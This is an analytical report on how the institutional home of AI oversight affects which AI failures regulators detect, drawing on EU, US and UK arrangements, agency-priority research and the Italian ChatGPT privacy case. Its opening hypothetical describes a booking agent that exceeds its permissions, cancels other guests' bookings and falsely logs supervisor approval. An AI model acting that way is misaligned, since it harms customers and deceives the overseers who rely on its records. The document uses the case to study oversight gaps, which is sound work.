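# How the institutional home of AI oversight shapes which risks get noticed

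## The regulators, the risks and what counts as noticing

Governments supervise artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through agencies set up for other purposes. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the Netherlands has chosen its privacy authority to lead supervision, Belgium has chosen its telecoms regulator, and Spain has built a new agency (Cabas Arráiz, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, 2026). In the United States, part of the work falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed false advertising and unfair competition. The *institutional home* of AI oversight is the agency, or type of agency, that a government puts in charge of it.

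Regulators differ in the laws they enforce, the people they hire and how they learn of problems. The same AI failure can therefore be treated as a data breach by one agency and a false advertisement by another, while a third sees no problem.

A travel company runs a customer-service agent, a chatbot that can also look up, change and cancel hotel bookings. It is built on a model from a large AI developer. The company has told the agent to open only the records of the customer it is chatting with, and to ask staff before cancelling anything. The company also promises on its website that a person approves every change. One Saturday, when no staff are on shift, a customer asks for a room in a full hotel. The agent searches other guests' records, cancels one of their bookings to free a room, and writes in the company's log that a supervisor approved it. By Monday it has done this eleven times.

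A privacy authority could call this a personal data breach because the agent opened records without permission. A consumer agency could call it false advertising because no person approved anything. A product-safety regulator would most likely take no interest, because nobody was hurt and it does not inspect products like booking agents.

### Deception, loss of control and misuse

Three failure modes make a good test of which risks an agency can notice. *Loss of control* means an AI system acting outside the limits its developer or user set, in a way they cannot readily stop or correct. The booking agent did this on a small scale. Official descriptions differ widely in how much harm they require. The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", with no minimum amount of harm.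 California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, is much narrower. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The loss of eleven hotel rooms would fit only the British description.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, break into computers or make abusive images. The system may work as designed, and criminal law may already cover the person misusing it. Some AI law also restricts the system itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The newest prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

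*Deception* causes more confusion, because people use the word for three different things. The first is a company misleading its customers. Consumer law calls this a *deceptive practice*, meaning a misleading statement or omission that is likely to affect what consumers decide. The travel company's promise of human approval would qualify. So might altering a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly disclosing it. *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that developers who do this could face legal risk under a policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026.

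In *model deception*, by contrast, the AI system itself misleads its users, developers or testers. The false log entry is an example, and it could happen at a company that had never told its customers anything untrue. When people use a model to mislead others, such as with cloned voices or forged documents, that is a form of misuse.

A rule aimed at one of these can easily miss the others. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes to carry labels. The Commission's stated aim is to reduce deception and manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The booking agent could comply by introducing itself as an AI in every chat and still falsify the log. SB 53 comes closer to covering deception by models. It requires developers to report a frontier model that deliberately evades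 their safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Four steps from failure to case

Before an agency can be said to have noticed a failure and to be in a position to act on it, four conditions have to hold:

1. The agency learns of the problem through a *detection channel*, such as a complaint, a breach notice, a crash report, a mandatory incident report or a test of its own.
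2. A *legal hook* makes the problem the agency's business. The hook is the fact that an agency must establish before it may act, for instance that a company processed personal data or made a misleading claim.
3. The agency's staff can understand what went wrong.
4. A remedy exists: the agency can order, fine, recall or otherwise change something.

The booking agent's weekend could drop out of sight at any of them.

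Most detection channels start with a person who realises that something is wrong. But the log shows a supervisor's approval for every cancellation, so the company may blame a careless employee, and the guests will probably assume that the hotel overbooked. Nobody complains about AI, and no breach notice goes out. Model deception is awkward for regulators because, when it succeeds, it hides the evidence that would have prompted a report.

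Regulators have been adding ways to report problems to them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes three at the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. In California, SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. They can file confidentially through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. All these channels still depend on someone who knows about a problem and is willing to report it. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando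 Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese article on the start of EU enforcement.

Suppose that one guest complains to the consumer agency. The website's promise gives the agency grounds to act. Without it the agency has a much weaker case, since the AI agent's false statement went to its own operator and influenced no customer's decision. A privacy authority would lose its grounds to act if the agent had worked from room numbers that nobody could link to a guest. SB 53 would not require a report, because there was no injury and because the duty to report falls on the developer of a frontier model, not on a travel company that rents one. National authorities under the AI Act would check whether the system was "high-risk". The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include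 exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and a hotel-booking agent resembles none of these. The agent acts in much the same way in every version of the story, while the facts around it change.

A complaint with valid grounds may still reach someone who reads it as a refund dispute. To see more in it, an investigator would need the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and the ability to tell a database error from a model that invented an approval to finish its task. Some oversight bodies have few staff for this kind of work. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to the country's AI minister in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan,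 2026).

A regulator's expertise matters as well as its headcount, since experts in one subject may know little about another. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compared the German candidates for AI supervision and found a different weakness in each. The information security office could identify technical risks but might not cover every part of the regulation. The network agency had a broad remit but perhaps too little AI expertise. The data protection authorities knew privacy well but might not fully address AI's wider effects.

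The available remedies also differ. A privacy authority could order the travel company to secure its records, and a consumer agency could make it remove the promise from its website. Neither order would change the model, which other companies' agents may also use. The AI Office can demand documents from the model's provider, evaluate the model and order corrective measures. It can also restrict the model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It is unclear whether the Office would use these powers over eleven hotel rooms.

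The model's deception may go unrecorded even if the privacy authority gets through every step and fines the travel company for loose access controls. The authority's decision will be about access controls and may not mention the invented approvals. It will then have noticed the event but missed the deception. Anyone who counts enforcement cases to find out which AI risks governments notice will count this one as a privacy case.

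### The five main homes

Novelli and colleagues compare creating a new agency for AI with using an existing one. A new agency can recruit people with the right skills, but it takes a long time to establish and may know little about particular industries. An existing agency already has an organisation and knowledge of its sector, but there is a risk of disputes over who does what, and the agency may narrow its focus to the sectors it already knows. For Germany, they preferred a compromise, a "competence centre" of AI specialists inside an existing authority such as the banking or network regulator. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the 14 national plans available in July 2025, found that the plans relied more on existing institutions than on new ones.

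| Home | Typical law | Legal hook | Detection channel | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy authority | Data protection law | Processing of personal data | Complaints; breach notices | Orders to change or stop the processing; fines | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Netherlands) |
| Consumer-protection agency | Law against unfair or deceptive practices | A misleading claim or omission, or an unfair practice | Complaints; press reports; civil investigative demands | Orders to stop; refunds or penalties in some cases | FTC (US) |
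| Product-safety regulator | Product or vehicle safety law | A defect or breach of standards in a covered product | Crash and injury reports; inspections | Recall, correction or withdrawal | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US) |
| Telecoms and communications regulator | Telecoms, broadcasting or online-platform law | A network or service that the law covers | Complaints; outage and security notices | Orders; fines | BIPT (Belgium) |
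| Dedicated AI body | AI-specific law | An AI model or system in a covered category | Requests for information; incident reports; whistleblowers; its own tests | Orders to correct or restrict; fines | AI Office (EU) |

In the table, a *civil investigative demand* is a civil subpoena that the FTC uses to gather evidence before any lawsuit. A *request for information* is the AI Office's formal demand for documents or answers from a model provider.

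Each row describes a typical case, and a real agency can fit more than one. When Belgium's telecoms regulator enforces the AI Act, it gains the legal powers of a dedicated AI body but keeps the staff and habits of a telecoms regulator. Security, emergency and financial agencies also play a part. California, for example, chose an emergency office.

### Who supervises AI in late 2026

In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones, which the AI Act calls *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, have stricter duties and must address risks that include loss of human control. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Most other AI systems fall to national *market surveillance authorities*, which check products on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal.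 The European Data Protection Supervisor fills this role for the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's page on these authorities.

Cabas Arráiz counts 72 authorities with AI Act duties in 30 European countries. About two-thirds of the countries spread the work across several sectoral agencies, and roughly a quarter concentrate it in one main body. Several governments are late in designating their authorities. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of 27 member states in March 2026. In June, the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed six states with no designated authority. The authorities also have less to enforce than they expected, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products,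 to August 2028.

The United States has no single federal regulator for AI. The FTC applies consumer law, and state attorneys general use existing consumer, privacy and professional licensing statutes (PYMNTS, *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

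The White House has taken a different approach. AI companies signed a voluntary accord that would in effect have them police themselves, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Days later, on 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that includes the FTC's chairman. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). A decision on a federal home for AI oversight may therefore not come before early 2027.

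The UK has a strong testing body but no frontier AI law. Existing regulators, including Ofcom for online platforms and the Competition and Markets Authority for consumer protection, apply their own statutes. The AI Security Institute examines frontier models, but it relies on voluntary cooperation and "is not a regulator", as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put it in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a statutory power to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The institute therefore has the expertise, but no guaranteed way to detect problems and no power of its own to fix them. In October 2026 the government said it would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but it has not yet settled the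 details.

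## Why agencies attend to some risks and not others

A regulator can have both a way to detect an AI failure and a legal basis for acting on it, and still do nothing. No agency has the staff to pursue everything within its powers, so officials have to choose what to pursue, and the law seldom dictates their choice. In the United States, courts generally decline to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, as Lee explains in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016).

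Most studies of how agencies choose which risks to attend to are about forestry and finance. None of the work below concerns AI, so predictions about AI regulators based on it could easily be wrong.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Nearly every regulator is a *multiple-goal agency*, one with several aims that compete for its staff, money and attention. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve new drugs quickly while keeping unsafe ones off the market. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) sets out to explain which goals lose when they conflict.

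Biber starts from a standard problem in economics, in which a "principal" delegates work to an "agent" but cannot watch everything the agent does. Here Congress is the principal and a federal agency is the agent. Congress rewards and punishes agencies through their budgets, oversight hearings and changes to their powers, but it can base those decisions only on results it can see.

Agencies put more effort into tasks that outsiders can measure accurately. If the measurements are full of errors, extra work may never show up in the agency's record, while the same work on a well-measured task almost certainly will. Agencies also favor tasks that make their other work easier over tasks that interfere with it. An agency will therefore do too little on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easy to measure.

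Even if an agency's staff want exactly what Congress wants, they will drift towards measurable goals as long as Congress is unsure of their motives and has to judge them by results.

An agency in this position has a reason to look for better measures, because with them it could get credit for the neglected work. Biber explains that it often fails to find them because some goals are hard to measure and others are too expensive to measure. Rare animals hide, for example, and people disagree about what makes a landscape beautiful. In the 1980s one researcher estimated that fully tracking a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year.

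Agencies also face internal obstacles. Governments often pay less than private employers, so agencies attract good staff by offering them a mission, and people who joined for that mission may have little interest in measuring something else. Agencies also tend to recruit from particular professions, each with its own idea of good work. When Congress adds a new duty, the agency already has settled habits. Biber borrows an example from the political scientist James Q. Wilson: the Federal Bureau of Investigation long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and organised crime, and less likely to lead to a corruption scandal.

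### Timber and owls

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. An 1897 law required the managers of the national forests to protect water supplies and produce timber. Congress added wildlife, recreation and grazing to these goals in 1960. In 1976 it required the Service to maintain the diversity of plant and animal species. Even so, logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s.

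Timber was easy to count, and the Forest Service used timber quotas to evaluate its field staff. In the 1950s more than 90% of its professional employees were foresters, who were judged in their profession by how well they managed trees for harvest. Some of the Service's planning software required a minimum amount of timber, whatever the effect on other resources.

In the 1970s wildlife biologists began to warn that logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to gather information about the owl. Biber cites one observer who said that officials preferred not to know more, because the knowledge could only conflict with what they were already doing, and that they later gave the lack of data as a reason not to act. In 1991 congressional auditors found that the Service and another land agency regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring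 their own plans required.

An agency that gives a goal low priority also tends not to collect the data that would show how poorly the goal is being met. For AI oversight, this is the most important effect of low priority, because without the data outsiders may not be able to tell a neglected risk from an absent one.

Biber does not claim that measurement and culture explain everything. The White House and members of Congress pressed the Service to cut more timber, and part of its budget came from timber sales. The Service may simply have been doing what the committees that controlled its funding wanted. Biber replies that its recruitment, training and promotion would have pushed it toward cutting more timber even without that pressure.

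Later events give this reply some support. Attitudes in the Service changed as it hired people from a wider range of professions, although new environmental laws were also pushing it to change. However, a survey published in 1994 found that employees thought the agency's main focus should be wildlife and recreation but was still timber. If they were right about timber, the reward system may by then have been a stronger influence than the staff's own beliefs.

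### A bank regulator that watched the customers

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had two jobs that competed in much the same way. It supervised "conduct", or how financial firms treated their customers, and it did "prudential" supervision, which meant checking that banks had enough capital and ready cash to survive a shock. One team did both jobs for each large bank. In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed, and the government injected £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse.

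The FSA later went through its own board papers for *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). They show how little of the board's formal business concerned the soundness of banks between January 2006 and July 2007:

| Board business | Items | Items on bank soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics discussed | 61 | 1 |
| Chief executive's reports | 110 | 1 |
| Reports by the director responsible for the big banks | 229 | 5 |

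Two of those last five items were about bids by Barclays and RBS for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, a purchase that played a large part in RBS's failure. The board discussed how regulators would divide their responsibilities, but not the risks of the purchase.

The FSA was, by contrast, busy with customers' problems, including the aftermath of mis-sold pensions and mortgage products and the troubled insurer Equitable Life. These problems had victims who complained. A bank that has taken on too much risk produces no such victims until it fails, and in good years it can look very successful. The FSA concluded that being responsible for both customer protection and bank soundness had created a danger that its attention would shift away from soundness in calm periods.

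The split mandate was only one of several causes. The international rules on bank capital were too weak, and most regulators and central bankers believed that financial innovation had made the system safer. British ministers also wanted "light touch" regulation. When Prime Minister Tony Blair complained about heavy-handed supervision in 2005, the FSA's chairman replied that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the country's largest banks. The minutes may also understate what the board talked about. Some members recalled discussing the risks to banks informally, but said they had thought those risks manageable, as most other people did. Even without conduct work, the FSA might well have made the same mistake.

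### Pressure and identity

The FSA favored its more visible duty, but Gilad (2015) argues in *Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks* that this varies among regulators with both duties. In Gilad's model, outside pressure interacts with an agency's identity, roughly its shared sense of what it is for, to determine which tasks get attention. Gilad compares the FSA with Israel's Supervisor of Banks before the financial crisis. Both came under strong pressure to do more about banks' alleged mistreatment of customers. Their different identities shaped how they responded, and therefore how much attention they paid to the banks' capital and cash.

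Gilad's account differs from Biber's in a way that matters for AI. Biber would predict what an agency will neglect by looking at what its overseers can measure, but on Gilad's account the same scandal could change one agency's priorities and barely affect another's.

Research on how the Israeli regulator answered its critics fits Gilad's view. Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013), in *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, found that the regulator replied to some public criticism and kept silent on other issues. *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* covers the regulator's responses from 1996 to 2012. The regulator tended to deny claims that its rules were excessive. It was more inclined to admit a problem when critics called the rules too lenient, though it mostly blamed others. Critics who understand an agency's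 weak spots may therefore be able to steer its attention. But both studies cover only this regulator and measure its public statements, which may differ from what its inspectors did.

The United States had almost the reverse of the FSA's case. Before the mortgage crisis of 2007, the Federal Reserve and other banking regulators had power over consumer credit as well as responsibility for sound banks, but Lee recounts that they treated consumer protection as the lesser priority. The official inquiry into the crisis called the Federal Reserve's failure to stem the flow of toxic mortgages a "prime example" of government neglect. Public complaints, then, do not always determine what an agency attends to. The Federal Reserve saw itself as a guardian of the banking system and put borrowers' problems second, which is easier to explain with Gilad's model than with a simple rule that noisy work crowds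 out quiet work.

### Splitting the regulator

In 2013 the British government replaced the Financial Services Authority with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, under the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees how a much larger number of firms behave.

Sam Woods, the head of the prudential regulator, gave the Financial Times the main argument for separating prudential from conduct regulation, in *The UK's financial watchdogs*. He said conduct work is "extremely voluminous and very noisy" and in good times can crowd out work on the stability of the financial system. Prudential problems are rare but very costly, and a supervisor may go years without a visible success. Staff who work only on prudential problems cannot drift to easier work.

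Howard Davies, a former chairman of the FSA, gave the same newspaper a less flattering explanation, calling the split "a political decision" that let the Conservatives blame the previous Labour government for the crisis. Woods also acknowledged the politics. Both accounts can be true, since a government may have a political motive for a sensible reform.

The record since then is hard to interpret. Banks have rebuilt their capital, but Woods noted that the political mood favoured this for most of the period. The real test of a separate regulator is whether it stays strict when politicians want it to relax, and Woods described that tension as recent. Meanwhile, the FCA took over consumer credit in 2014, which added 35,000 firms, and later gained responsibilities for cryptocurrency. By 2022 only a third of its staff had confidence in its leadership, and it faced heavy criticism for its supervision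 of London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed in 2019. The split gave bank soundness its own regulator but did not stop the conduct regulator's duties from growing. Biber treats splitting agencies as one of several possible remedies, all with drawbacks.

### An invented example

The pull towards visible work can be strong. A hypothetical regulator with ten investigators has 120 staff-months a year. It can use them on complaint cases, such as one against a company that refuses refunds for a faulty chatbot, or on loss-of-control inquiries into AI agents.

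| | Complaint case | Loss-of-control inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-months needed | 2 | 20 |
| Probability of a visible result | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected visible results per staff-month | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Cases in a year, if the agency did nothing else | 60 | 6 |
| Expected visible results in that year | 48 | 0.6 |

Complaint cases produce 80 times as many visible results for the same staff time. To decide which work is more useful, however, the regulator needs to know how much harm each result prevents. Let *C* be the harm that a successful complaint case averts and *L* the harm that a successful inquiry averts, and assume that unsuccessful work averts nothing. The inquiry is the better use of time if

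0.1 × *L* ÷ 20 > 0.8 × *C* ÷ 2,

which simplifies to *L* > 80 × *C*.

Suppose that a successful complaint case saves customers £500,000, and that the average is £400,000 once unsuccessful cases are counted. An inquiry takes ten times as long, so to be a better use of time it would have to save more than £4 million on average. Since nine inquiries in ten find nothing, a successful one would have to save more than £40 million.

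Many inquiries would avert less than £40 million of harm even if they succeeded, and the regulator would then be right to stick to complaints. But if a successful inquiry averts £200 million, a year of inquiries averts an expected £120 million, compared with £24 million for a year of complaint cases.

The head of the agency still has a strong reason to choose the complaints. They produce about 48 results to show the legislature, while six inquiries have a 53% chance of producing none. Even one inquiry takes the time of ten complaint cases, which would produce eight results on average. If the inquiry does prevent a disaster, the agency head has no visible event to cite at the next budget hearing.

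In practice, the £200 million and the one-in-ten chance would be guesses, and better arithmetic would not fix that. The FSA had a formal method for scoring firms by the impact and probability of the risks they posed, but until May 2008 its probability scores did not put any of the largest British banks in the "High" category. A formula can direct attention to a rare, severe risk only if somebody has estimated that risk, and this work is also slow and produces few visible results.

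### The trouble with a core mission

One response is to give each agency a single job. Lee takes the idea seriously but thinks people rely on it too much. Lee defines an agency's "core mission" as the part of its legal duties that the agency and its observers regard as its real purpose. Statutes rarely define a core mission, and a new duty has the same legal rank as an old one. In practice, though, an agency filters the duties Congress adds later through its original purpose.

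Lee gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934. Most people see its mission as protecting investors, but in 1977 Congress also gave it the job of policing bribes that companies pay to foreign officials. Decades later, after the SEC had vigorously enforced the ban, scholars still argued that foreign bribery was outside its mission.

Lee accepts that a narrow mission motivates staff, builds expertise and reduces the number of conflicting aims an agency has to balance.

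The main drawback is that agencies leave problems outside their mission unaddressed, as the Federal Reserve did with mortgage lending. Lee accepts that every agency has to set priorities but objects to basing them on mission, because a problem's fit with an agency's mission is a poor guide to how urgent or serious the problem is. A privacy authority would make this mistake if it put a minor data leak ahead of a dangerous AI agent because leaks are its specialty.

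Creating more single-purpose agencies also has drawbacks, because they have to coordinate and may duplicate each other's work. Lee describes a dispute over air pollution permits for an offshore oil platform, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted stricter standards than the Department of the Interior. A court sided with Interior, and Congress took another eleven years to give the EPA the power it wanted. Dividing the responsibility had turned the conflict between energy and clean air into a dispute between two agencies instead of one within a single agency. Congress gave the bribery cases to the SEC partly to avoid duplication, since the SEC already had investigators who could handle them.

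Lee also shows that an agency can use an old tool to regulate a new subject. Around 1990, the FTC began to regulate companies' environmental claims about their products. It had no special knowledge of the environment, and one of its commissioners had doubts, but it knew how to deal with misleading advertising. Some critics later complained that it had not gone far enough. A consumer agency could take up AI safety in the same way, when a company makes a false promise about its system's safety. The agency would then judge the promise and might never need to find out how the system behaves.

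Lee offers no way to calculate which arrangement has the smallest disadvantages overall, and concedes that precise figures are unlikely. Supporters of a broad agency tend to count only the disadvantages of several narrow ones, and supporters of narrow agencies tend to count only those of a broad one. The argument is useful because it makes people compare both.

### Predictions for AI regulators

These accounts suggest that an agency will pay more attention to an AI failure when it resembles harms the agency already handles and when investigating it is likely to produce a visible result. A fair test would include only failures that the agency could legally have pursued, because a privacy authority that ignores an AI system with no personal data may have no legal power to investigate it.

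Fines alone are also a poor measure of attention, because they come late and only when a case succeeds. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, an analysis of American bank regulators, looks for an agency's priorities in its internal organisation and how it allocates resources. An AI regulator's priorities can similarly be seen in where it assigns staff, what information it demands and which inquiries it opens.

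| Home | Likely to get attention | Likely to get little attention, even where the agency could act | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy authority | Data leaks and unlawful use of personal data | Why an AI system went beyond its instructions when it opened personal records | A data case that also examines the system's loss of control or its false reports |
| Consumer-protection agency | Companies' false claims about AI, especially where customers lost money | Model deception that few customers notice | A major inquiry into a model's behaviour that begins without complaints or press coverage |
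| Product-safety regulator | Crashes and injuries, including those that result from loss of control | Near misses, and false reports by a system that has hurt nobody | A recall or major inquiry that rests only on tests or near misses |
| Telecoms and communications regulator | Misuse that travels over networks and platforms, such as scam calls and fake images | New AI duties unrelated to communications, such as checks on hiring software | Substantial staff and casework on those other uses soon after the agency takes them on |
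| Dedicated AI body | Model deception and loss of control, along with missing documents and missed deadlines | Long technical inquiries that will probably find nothing | No more attention to loss of control than elsewhere, or regular long inquiries despite few visible results |

As the product-safety row indicates, regulators who are not AI specialists can also notice loss of control, contrary to a common assumption. If a car does not respond to its driver's controls and hits a wall, the result is a crash report, which safety regulators know how to handle. They are likely to be much worse at noticing when a system does something equally alarming without hurting anyone.

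A dedicated AI body is the hardest case for the theory. Its mission and its staff's training should lead it to look for risks that other agencies miss. But it also has several goals, and counting the companies that filed their paperwork on time is easier than showing that a model will stay under control. If Biber is right, it will spend a growing share of its time on paperwork unless its overseers give it credit for inquiries that find nothing.

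In Biber's case, the Forest Service was still strongly focused on timber years after Congress had told it to broaden its goals. If older agencies move staff and money to unfamiliar AI risks within a year or two of becoming responsible for them, inertia is weaker than that case suggests.

Gilad's model is easiest to check when several agencies face the same incident. If the model is right, the agencies should ask different questions, reflecting how each sees its purpose, and public anger should move some of them more than others. If they all demand the same information and worry about the same harm, their institutional homes explain little, and their laws, leaders or budgets may explain more.

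## Privacy authorities

European privacy authorities were handling AI cases well before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece took action against Clearview AI, which had collected and indexed more than three billion images of faces. The Dutch authority dealt with a tax office whose scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax office argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

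### The case for privacy authorities

In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national privacy authorities coordinate their work, urged governments to put those authorities in charge of high-risk AI. It cited their experience of writing guidance and bringing cases on AI (Law Society Gazette, *Give data watchdogs key AI role*, 2024) and their knowledge of how AI affects fundamental rights (Agence Europe, *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*). Privacy authorities are used to harms that a product inspector would not record as injuries, such as an AI system wrongly refusing someone a benefit or a job interview.

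Privacy authorities' independence matters most when the government itself is using the AI. EU law forbids ministers to give these authorities instructions, so they can more easily investigate a police force or a border agency. The AI Act reflects this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2026), told members of the European Parliament in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* that the privacy authority or a body that meets the same conditions must supervise high-risk systems in areas such as border management and justice.

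Wiewiórowski also made the practical point that market surveillance authorities deal mainly with high-risk systems, while privacy authorities keep their full powers over any AI system that processes personal data. A privacy inspector could keep investigating the hotel-booking agent even if an AI Act inspector set its file aside because the agent is not high-risk. Market surveillance authorities must also tell privacy authorities about serious incidents.

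The EDPB was arguing for its own members, and it also asked for more staff and money for them. Wiewiórowski was open about the limits of his own office, which is running a pilot partly to find out whether it has the technical skills to supervise trials of new AI systems. The office's first check for prohibited AI practices was a letter asking the EU's institutions to examine their own systems. None reported a prohibited practice, though they may have had some they didn't recognise.

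### What privacy law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, using and disclosing data. The law puts most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Five of these duties matter most for AI:

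- **Legal basis:** The controller needs a ground that the law recognises, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest", before it uses personal data. This includes using the data to train a model.
- **Transparency:** It must tell people what it does with their data, even if they have never used its product.
- **Accuracy:** It must take reasonable steps to correct or erase false data about people.
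- **Security:** It must protect the data against leaks and against unauthorised access or changes.
- **Data protection by design:** It must build safeguards into a system from the start.

The most serious breaches can cost a company €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Authorities learn of problems through complaints, which a campaign group can file on someone's behalf, and through breach notices. A controller must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Authorities can also open inquiries on their own initiative, often in response to news reports.

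### The Italian ChatGPT case

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The company traced the fault to a piece of open-source software, fixed it the same day, and identified 440 people in Italy who might have been affected.

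Italy's privacy authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), learned of the leak from the press, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had sent a breach notice to the Irish authority instead. The company was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland, and said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the notice with the others.

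On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. The order covered much more than the leak. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, that it had no legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. None of these problems had caused the leak, but the leak gave the Garante a reason to look at ChatGPT, and it went on to examine most of what data protection law covered.

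Twelve days later the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine demands. They included a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, an age check and a public information campaign. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April. OpenAI later told the Garante that when it could not correct a false statement about a person, it stopped the model from giving out any of that person's information.

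The final decision came in November 2024. It concerned OpenAI's conduct up to the spring of 2023:

| Duty | What the Garante objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting breaches | OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the leak | Violation |
| Legal basis | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 | Violation |
| Transparency | The privacy notice was only in English and told non-users nothing | Violation |
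| Protection of minors | ChatGPT had no age check, although its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission | Violation |
| Obeying the Garante's orders | OpenAI ran the information campaign without agreeing it with the Garante, and on too small a scale | Violation |
| Accuracy | ChatGPT gave false information about people | Undecided; sent to Ireland |

OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU began using it as a service. It had started its legal paperwork in January 2023 and finished a first draft in February. The Garante answered that a company must choose its legal basis before it starts using the data.

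The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

### The one-stop shop

The annulment depended on which country's authority had the power to decide. When a company processes data across borders and has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority takes the lead. This rule, the GDPR's "one-stop shop", spares companies from answering to every national authority separately. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act for the people in its own country.

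OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought formal charges, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante then sent the accuracy charge to Ireland, because ChatGPT was still making mistakes about people, and kept the charges about conduct it considered finished.

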